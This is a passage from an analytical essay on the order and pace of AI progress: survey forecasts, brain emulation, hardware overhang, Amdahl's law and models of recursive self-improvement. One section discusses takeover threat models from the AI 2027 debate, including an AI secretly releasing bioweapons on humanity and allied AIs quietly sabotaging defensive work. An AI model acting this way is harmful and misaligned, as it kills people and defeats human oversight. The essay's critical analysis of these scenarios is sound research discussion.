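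Moravec's paradox does not give a reliable order, though. Transcribing speech in a noisy room is a perceptual task, but by Alexander's grading AI matched people at it in 2022, ahead of the 2016 forecast. The supply of training data explains this case better. Developers can train models on huge amounts of recorded speech, text and computer code, but there is no comparable record of how hard people's fingers press on a shirt as they fold it. Robotics companies have to collect much of that data themselves, often by having people operate robots by hand. This fits Levermore's finding that progress had been faster than the 2016 researchers expected in text and code, and slower in robotics.

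How easily someone can check an answer also matters. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever worked. A computer can run a program against a set of tests or check a formal proof line by line, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. A robot learning to fold shirts gets far fewer, because someone has to crumple the shirt again each time. Novels are also hard to check, because no test can reliably predict whether one will sell. The 2016 researchers expected an AI-written bestseller in 2049, only a year before the Putnam result, even though Putnam answers can be checked against a key.

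Games fit neither explanation well. They provide unlimited practice and an instant score, yet Levermore found that AI had progressed on them more slowly than forecast. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected superhuman play at Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, in only three years, but by Alexander's account no AI had managed it by 2023. The most likely reason is that few well-funded labs cared. The Go milestone is slow because it allows an AI only as many practice games as a human plays, which takes away its main advantage. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol two months before the survey began, but by the survey's estimate it had practised on about a hundred million games, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee's lifetime.

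Anyone who had known in 2016 how much AI progress depends on data and ways to check answers could have predicted that AI would succeed at the Putnam math competition well before it could do laundry. But the supply of data and ways to check answers depends partly on what developers choose to build, so the order can change when somebody invests in robot data or a good simulator.

### Every task, but not every job

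The surveys' forecasts for the end of the sequence seem inconsistent. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the two dates should be close together. In 2016, the median estimates were 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations. In 2023, they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

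The journal version of the 2023 study, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), does not explain the gap but mentions some possible causes. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and thinking about a real surgeon may make automation seem further away.

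Respondents may also have confused what machines could do with what employers would adopt, although the survey explicitly told them to think about feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, makes the same mistake when it describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment.

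The wording matters even within the question about tasks. In 2023, people who had to name a year for a 50 per cent chance gave answers that averaged 17 years, while the figure was 34 years for those who had to give probabilities for fixed periods.

These inconsistencies affect the order of the milestones as well as their dates. In the 2023 results, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task was 2047, but the dates for being able to replace surgeons and AI researchers were later. Different people answered the different questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the combined answers put events in an impossible order. Anyone who builds a timetable from such surveys has to decide which answers to ignore.

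### Milestones that changed less than expected

People care about milestones mostly because of what they expect to follow. Mastery of chess arrived decades before the general intelligence that was supposed to come with it. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual work. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored of chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, but it could do nothing else.

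The Turing test has a similar history. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone concluded that AI had reached human level, though Kurzweil's bet with Kapor uses a much longer and harder version of the test.

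Some milestones do have the expected effect. Once ChatGPT could write a passable history essay, schools had to rethink homework within months. This happened because the ability to write essays mattered in itself, whereas chess and conversation were used as tests of broader ability. Such tests work only as long as there is no narrow way to pass them, and engineers are good at finding one.

The mathematics results are a recent example. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected machines to solve a famous open problem three years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A reader who treated the list as a sequence would conclude from a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis that machines had already overtaken people at everything, including physical tasks such as laundry.

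### Order within a narrow field

Milestones within the same field arrive in a much more regular order. The researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants before it solved famous open problems, and it did, although both happened decades sooner than they expected. In programming, AI wrote short sorting routines before it could complete projects that take a skilled person a day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures this progress using an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts.

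This regularity makes sense because a long programming task contains many short ones, so an AI that fails at the short ones will usually fail at the whole. Suppose a task has n steps, the AI gets each right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is then pⁿ. At 99 per cent reliability per step, it completes about half of 69-step tasks, and at 99.9 per cent, about half of 693-step tasks. Real systems can notice and repair mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative. Longer tasks should still generally come later, which makes this the kind of sequence for which Heilbroner's argument works.

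Knowing the order in which AI abilities will arrive does not make it any easier to predict when they will arrive. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming problems sorted by how hard people find them. When it was published in 2025, the best model solved 53 per cent of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones, so human difficulty was a good guide to which problems models would solve next. In a later survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one quarter's set of problems.

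Someone who believes in a set path to superintelligence could reply that AI only needs to master programming and then AI research, because it can then work out the rest. Nobody would need to know in advance whether surgery or house wiring comes next. In 2016, the surveyed researchers put their own profession close to the end. Depending on where they had studied, they expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in about 80 to 124 years, and surgeons in 31 to 46 years. But their record on mathematics is a reason to doubt that forecast, and AI research has much in common with the fields where AI has advanced fastest. It consists largely of writing code, and many of its results are easy to measure. The reply is weakest for the parts of the job that are harder to check, such as choosing which expensive experiment to run when the results take months.

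## How much depends on how hard AI is compared with other technologies?

Technologies other than AI could also lead to superintelligence or change what happens when it arrives. The order in which these technologies arrive depends on how much work and discovery AI needs compared with each of the others. If AI alone turned out to be twice as hard as people expected, another technology could arrive first, but if all of them did, they would arrive later and might keep the same order.

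Nobody can measure in advance how hard AI is compared with other technologies, because the hardest part of an invention is usually the part people don't yet understand. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) correctly forecast the part that could be measured, which was computing power. He multiplied the brain's number of neurons, synapses per neuron and signalling rate to get an upper estimate of about 10^17 operations per second. He took a lower estimate of 10^14 from Moravec's comparison of the retina with robot vision programs. By extrapolating Moore's law, the trend of computing power doubling every year or two, he expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. They reached them in 2005 and 2018.

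He did much worse on software. He thought backpropagation, which adjusts each connection in a neural network according to how much it contributed to an error, was fine for a few thousand neurons, but he wrote that "it doesn't scale well". He had more hope of copying the brain's learning rules. He thought there might be only two or three, and believed neuroscientists were close to finding them. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections, while neuroscientists are still working out how the brain learns.

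### The branches people saw in 1998

In his comment on Vinge's essay that year, Bostrom worked out what would follow if superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology or after it. He used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that can build almost anything molecule by molecule.

If superintelligence came first, he expected it to develop nanotechnology quickly. The world might change radically even before that, though the Earth would not become a giant computer within days.

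If nanotechnology came first, people could easily build hardware more powerful than a brain. Bostrom guessed that neural networks or simulated evolution would then produce superintelligence within perhaps a few years. But if software proved much harder than hardware, people might scan outstanding human brains and run them at high speed, so the first superintelligences would be copies of people. If people couldn't scan brains either, superintelligence would come later. Technology would still advance very fast by the standards of 1998, but he did not expect a Singularity in that case, because complicated machines would remain very hard to design.

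All of these branches can lead to superintelligence, but the first superintelligence might be either a program with whatever values its developers gave it or someone who was once an ordinary human.

Anders Sandberg, another commentator in the same discussion, showed how a delay in one technology can redirect another. Moore's law implied that chip components would reach the nanoscale around 2020. If nanotechnology was slightly harder than expected and the components were not ready until 2030, the chip industry might lower its expectations and write more efficient software, or build machines with huge numbers of processors working in parallel. By 2030 the industry might have gone so far in another direction that it no longer wanted the new components.

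Something similar did happen, but earlier and for a different reason. From about 2005, manufacturers could not make single processors much faster without overheating them, so they put more processors side by side. Graphics chips already worked this way, and AI researchers found that they suited neural networks very well. A forecaster who followed only the speed of single processors would have seen progress stall just as the hardware that AI needed was becoming cheap.

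### How often the slower technology wins

A ranking of technologies by expected date is less informative than it looks. Suppose two technologies arrive independently, with median waits of 30 and 45 years. Suppose each wait has a lognormal distribution, so its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The faster technology then has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 13 and 67 years from now, which is a reasonable amount of uncertainty for something nobody knows how to build.

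The technology with the later median comes first if the logarithm of its wait is smaller than the other's. On average it is larger, by ln 45 − ln 30, or about 0.41, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13. The order reverses if the difference falls more than about 0.36 standard deviations below its average. This happens about 36 per cent of the time, so a plan that assumes the technology with the earlier median will come first would be wrong in more than a third of cases.

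The order is easier to predict when the difficulty is better known. If the standard deviation were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the chance of a reversal would fall to about 17 per cent. Shared causes also make the order a little easier to predict, since a world war or a scientific boom might move both dates in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms, the chance of a reversal is about 31 per cent. The Uncertain Future, a web tool from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lets people combine their own guesses in a similar way.

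Bostrom thought that either technology would fairly soon lead to the other, so the second date would depend heavily on the first. The example leaves this out, though it mattered a lot to him.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. It was appealing because it seemed to require no theory of intelligence. Researchers would preserve a brain, slice it, photograph the slices, trace the connections and run the result.

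*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes as the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably make something up.

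Researchers need to record a brain's activity, map its structure and turn both into a working model. Recording has progressed the slowest. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at the same time while distinguishing individual signals. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, usually too slowly to catch individual signals.

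Mapping has improved much faster. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. No earlier map of this kind has as many neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 500,000 times as many as the fly.

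At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030 and gives $100 billion as the threshold for mapping a human brain. That may be optimistic, since mammals' neurons are large and complicated in shape, and people still have to correct the software's tracing errors.

A wiring diagram of a brain is not enough to emulate it. Biologists have had the diagram for the worm *C. elegans* for forty years and still can't emulate the worm faithfully. The diagram leaves out most of the chemistry and doesn't show how connections change as the animal learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post written with an AI model's help, explains why these changes are so hard to study. The imaging methods that show single synapses in full detail destroy the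 tissue, so nobody can use them to compare the same brain before and after it learns something. The author suspects that a copy with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble the original person after long-term drug use, recognisable but with a different personality.

Lifelike behaviour doesn't show that a brain model is faithful. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to link the two. The simulated fly walked like a real one, even though worms have no legs. After the release of the male fly's wiring diagram, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these demonstrations worked and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those whose code he could find did not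 cover the whole path from the fly's senses to its movements.

Some of the earlier optimism came from experts. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate a rodent's brain, said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. He later helped launch the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded with roughly a billion euros over a decade. The project produced useful tools and data but did not build a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* now puts human brain emulation "likely a few decades away".

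AI systems already write software and solve research-level problems in mathematics. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so whole brain emulation could still produce it first, but very few people expect that.

AI's lead partly reflects effort, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that spending on that scale would bring emulation meaningfully closer. That sounds right, but AI attracts more funding because a half-finished language model is already a useful product, whereas a partial emulation of a mouse brain is hard to sell.

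The same author doubts that even superintelligent AI could achieve emulation immediately. Preserving and staining the tissue takes weeks, scanning one human brain within a year might take 16,000 microscopes, and researchers would want to practise on mice first. The post estimates that the whole process would take six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. AI 2027 describes a future in which AI comes first and then supplies the other technologies, with uploading available by 2029.

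### Nanotechnology and better brains

Nanotechnology in Bostrom's sense is even further behind. Chip makers build structures a few nanometres across, and biochemists design new proteins, but nobody has a machine that can assemble nearly any object from molecules. Forecasters also have no trend like the falling cost per neuron from which to extrapolate a date.

A more basic problem with biological enhancement is that people grow slowly. A few companies already offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence. Even if a much stronger technique became available tomorrow, the children born using it would not be doing research until around 2050. Drugs or gene therapy for adults would avoid the delay, but no known treatment makes a healthy adult dramatically more intelligent. Biological enhancement could still matter if AI stalled for decades.

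The computer-aided route is harder to judge. In 1998, Max More thought superintelligence would most likely come from better integration of people and machines. Brain implants have let paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but they have not made anyone superhuman. Ordinary screens and keyboards have worked better, and a mathematician with a good AI model can now do things that neither could have done alone a few years ago. But almost all of the improvement has come from the AI, so this kind of enhancement now depends on how hard AI is to develop, and it is no longer much of an alternative to AI.

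### When the hardware comes first

Relative difficulty also affects how abruptly AI arrives. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Many such systems can then exist as soon as the first one does.

Suppose that in some year a company can afford the hardware to run one human-level AI, but nobody knows how to write the software. If the software takes another ten years and computing per dollar doubles every two years, there will be five doublings, and the same money will buy enough hardware to run 32 copies. If the software takes twenty years, the company will be able to run 1,024.

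In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) drew a conclusion from this that he and Carl Shulman had presented at a conference. If the software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as a rich project can barely afford to run it, and any intelligence explosion will at first grow only as fast as the hardware does. If the software is hard to write, AI will come late, when plenty of cheap hardware is available, so the explosion could be very sharp. He thought it difficult to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

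Sandberg suspected that software was the harder part. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. He thought the necessary insights came one after another and that extra people could not speed them up much, so 10,000 researchers would probably not achieve in one year what 1,000 could achieve in ten.

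AI has since turned out to depend on hardware more than this suggests. Leading developers train models on about as much computing power as they can get, which is closer to his early, gentler case. But his argument concerned the computing power needed to run an AI, and modern systems need far more for training than for running. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token (a word or part of one) takes about three times as much computation as producing one. If a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months, the same computers could in theory produce 45 trillion in the next three months, or 500 billion a day. If a professional reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day, that is equivalent to five million professionals. The practical number would be much lower, because computers run models less efficiently than they train them and models often use many tokens to think before answering.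 Still, there would probably soon be many copies of even an early human-level AI.

Emulation could also have an overhang. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a central estimate of 20,000 high-end AI chips to run one human emulation in real time. If the scanning and modelling took another twenty years and computing power per dollar continued to double every two years, an emulation would then cost about as much to run as 20 of those chips do today.

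This arithmetic also matters for proposals to pause AI research. If a ten-year pause stopped only software work while chips kept improving, whoever resumed the work would start with 32 times as much computing power per dollar. A pause that also slowed chip production would avoid this, but in 2010 Sandberg asked who would want to slow down Moore's law. Governments have since restricted exports of advanced chips, though these restrictions mostly change who has the chips.

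### What could still come in a different order

AI has pulled ahead of emulation, nanotechnology and biological enhancement, but it is still unknown how hard it is compared with several other technologies. If AI surpasses people at mental work while robots remain clumsy, it will need people to build factories and run experiments, which would slow it down and give them some bargaining power. If capable robots are already cheap, it could expand much faster. Its speed may also depend on how hard it is to build chips and power stations, since better software is of limited use without machines to run it.

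The order in which technologies are developed matters most for alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. If alignment turns out to be harder than building superintelligence, nobody may be able to control the first superintelligence. A fixed list of milestones is little help in predicting this, because it usually tracks what AI can do and omits progress in safety work.

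Defensive technology raises the same problem. In one of the AI 2027 scenario's two endings, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objected mainly that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

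Buterin roughly estimated that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and stronger immune systems one and a half times. Together these give a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20. He wrote that this would stop even measles, which infects around 12 to 18 people per case when nobody is immune. At a factor of 18 that is about right, since each case would infect at most one other person on average. At a factor of 10 measles would still spread, and an engineered disease might be worse. But his argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because he thinks a high chance of an attack even partly failing could deter an AI that is already powerful and has a lot to lose.

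He expects defenders to win in computer security eventually, because developers will be able to use AI to find the bugs in their code before releasing it. He also wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them, to protect them against persuasion.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, replied that in this ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular method of attack, but he expected power to be too concentrated by then for one to exist. He also guessed that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, and that a six-month lead would probably be decisive. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski pointed out that the defences would also come from AI, so if all the best AIs were allied against people,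 they could quietly do the defensive work badly.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, thought a six-month lag mattered less than Kokotajlo did, because rolling out equipment across the world takes years. He also suggested asking human experts for their own list of the most promising defences, since an AI that left out an obviously good idea would look suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would ever agree on what counted as suspicious.

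Demski's reply is the best answer to Buterin, because it explains how medicine could advance quickly while protection does not. The reply works only if there is no trustworthy AI close to the frontier, so much of the disagreement depends on the relative difficulty of alignment. It is also weaker against defences that don't need advanced AI. People already know how to make air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, and could install them before any superintelligence existed to interfere. Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines leave more room for this.

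### Changing the order on purpose

If the order matters and isn't fixed, people can try to influence it. In 2002, Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. It fits his conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability if research continues, because the timing may then be the main thing they can change.

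Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, develop the idea for synthetic biology and AI. They want governments and funders to consider technologies together and favour defences, safety measures and safer substitutes. They take low-emission energy as their example, which governments have promoted sooner than the market would have. The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

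Buterin's proposals follow the same logic. He favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware to slow risky AI, and notes that some of the technology for securing hardware would also help inspectors verify it. He would rather strengthen the defences of potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt down attackers. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible, and that the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy however good the defences are.

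Brain emulation shows how hard it can be to choose which technology to speed up. In 2010, Sandberg suggested accelerating it to avoid a late and sudden AI takeoff. He thought it would probably also be good if insights from the research sped up AI, since AI would then arrive before a large overhang built up. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against the research, although it describes an emulated person as a mostly aligned form of AGI. A common worry is that AI developers would use discoveries about the brain long before anyone completed an emulation. The effect may be small either way. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day.

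Low-emission energy was an easier case than AI, because people knew what the danger was and which technologies could replace fossil fuels. In 1998, anyone who shared Bostrom's view of backpropagation would have had little reason to worry about it, even if they wanted to slow the riskiest route to superintelligence. Choosing defences takes less foresight when they are useful anyway. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would reduce ordinary flu even if superintelligence never arrived.

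## How do economic conditions change the pace and the order?

A technology may work for years before it changes much, because people have to pay for it, build things with it and reorganise their work around it. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the philosopher Max More argued that this would be true even of superintelligence. He had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive eventually, but he thought a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world. It would also have to run experiments, wait for the results and work mostly at the pace of slower organisations. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He therefore expected even a sudden invention to have gradual effects, and predicted a surge rather than a Singularity.

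Max More thought that a few superintelligences would make little difference, and that millions working together would bring rapid improvements but no sudden break with the past. The larger number is more realistic, since developers could probably run many copies. He also thought physical change would take time, though the delay would be much shorter if advanced robotics and nanotechnology came before superintelligence.

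Hanson reached a similar conclusion from a model of investment, which also produced his estimate of a century and a half. Investors fund the most promising projects first and work down the list until the next project would not pay enough. A technology that makes a moderate number of projects much more profitable may not raise growth at all, because rivals race to be first and start each project as soon as it is barely worth doing, which uses up the extra profit. For the world economy to grow very fast, a technology has to improve even the worst investment that anyone still makes, so it has to make almost every kind of capital more productive. Nearly free electricity generation would not be enough, because most of what consumers paid for electricity went to delivery.

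Hanson estimated a date by calculating the share of the world's capital that went into making more capital, adjusted for gains that go to people other than the investor. This share rises from 13 per cent in 1750 to 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995, and would approach 100 per cent around 2150. The date is unreliable because he inferred the shares from growth rates for only four years and called the growth estimate for 1750 very crude.

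Hanson's condition for fast growth is more useful than his date. Human-level AI might meet that condition, since almost every investment needs labour. Hanson came to think so himself, writing in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that human-level machine intelligence "would do nicely" as the cause of a revolutionary speedup. He estimated that if the speedup followed the pattern of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the world economy would double every week to month instead of every 15 years or so.

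### When ideas get harder to find

More and Hanson were mainly concerned with what happens after AI becomes very capable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad doubts that AI can improve itself so quickly. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

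One of his main examples is Moore's law. Chip makers kept it going from 1971 to 2014 by putting far more money and people into research, even though that research became eighteen times less productive. This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop would fail. At one doubling every two years, the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of components. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, and nothing else had limited progress, it would have accelerated despite the rising difficulty.

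Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power bring only steady gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, gained rating points at a roughly constant rate while their computing power grew exponentially. But whether the gains look steady depends on the units. In the standard chess rating system, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a plausible measure that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a fair candidate, although it measures the length of tasks, not the intelligence they require.

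Hanson thinks that feedback loops are common but usually run out quickly. In *Fund UberTool?*, a 2008 blog post, he described groups of tools that help improve one another, such as machine tools that help make better machine tools. He counted no more than three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

### The slowest step

Thorstad's other main argument concerns bottlenecks. If people can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. The general formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl:

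speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that a company automates, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster the automated part becomes. If a company automates 80 per cent of its research and does that part ten times as fast, p is 0.8, s is 10, and the research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time, the research would go only 5 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 20 per cent.

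The formula also shows how much the last few tasks matter. The limit is 5 when 80 per cent of the work is automated, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. Someone who expects automation to stall at 80 per cent will therefore make a very different forecast from someone who expects it to reach 99 per cent, even if they agree about everything AI can do today. This is the central issue in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay whose author expects AI to take substantially longer than the scenario suggests.

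Economists call the slow tasks "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output, so by Amdahl's formula an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. That estimate is reasonable for more of the existing kind of software, but it is too low for AI that can do most jobs, because such AI would speed up far more than 2 per cent of the economy.

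*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents a growth model based on weak links and past US data. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), output in that model is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

Amdahl's formula is the pessimistic extreme because it assumes that doing more of one task can never make up for doing less of another. Researchers can often make such trades, for example by running many small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the limit as (1/(1 − p))^(1/(1 − σ)), where p is the share of work automated and σ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's limit, so automating 80 per cent of the work gives at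 most a fivefold gain. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the limit is about 62-fold. Nobody has measured σ well for AI research, and Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible.

### When AI supplies the research labour

Growth economists have a standard way to describe the contest between research effort and rising difficulty. Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it can do on a given amount of computing power, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

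dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and A would reach infinity in a finite time if the equation held forever. If the ratio is below 1, growth slows down. Solomonoff's equation for the falling cost of computing is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so he assumed that ideas never get harder to find.

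A ratio just above 1 would not produce a sudden jump, however. Ten doublings of A make AI about a thousand times as efficient. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling after full automation takes a year, all ten would take 3.3 years at a ratio of 2, 7.5 years at 1.2 and 14 years at 0.8. Whether the ratio is above or below 1 matters a great deal in the long run, but less over the first few years.

Researchers estimate the ratio by dividing the past growth rate of AI's efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli compares his result with 2025 results from Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill.

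| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges include values above and below 1, so the data are not enough to tell whether the loop would accelerate. The measurements are also rough. Tadepalli estimates the growth of research effort from staff numbers at AI companies since late 2022, but his main efficiency figure covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

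Tadepalli also splits the feedback loop into two parts. AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, and it has to learn new ones. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same computers over more work. Tadepalli found that AI was probably learning new tasks fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency was borderline. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, which seems right, since the result depends heavily on the ranges he chose for his inputs.

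In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether the loop was already strong enough. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For the loop to be strong enough, they calculated, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive after models had gained about 16 points. That works out at 9 per cent per point, short of the 15 per cent needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high.

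On this evidence, progress was not yet accelerating by itself. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would average about 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes AI that designs its own successor as "not inevitable" but possibly closer than most institutions are prepared for.

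### Whether computing power is the limit

The simple model leaves out experiments. Researchers test most of their ideas about AI by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. A million AI researchers would make little progress if they all had to wait for the same computers.

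Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Their main model suggests that it does so easily, so a shortage would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggests that labour can hardly replace computing power, so extra research achieves little without more computers. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

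Evidence on past algorithms makes the pessimistic answer somewhat more plausible. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of the size of the training run. The rest came from innovations that help more as companies use more computing power. If computing power had stayed fixed, much of this progress might never have appeared. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may instead have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. With fixed computing power, they might have looked for different ones.

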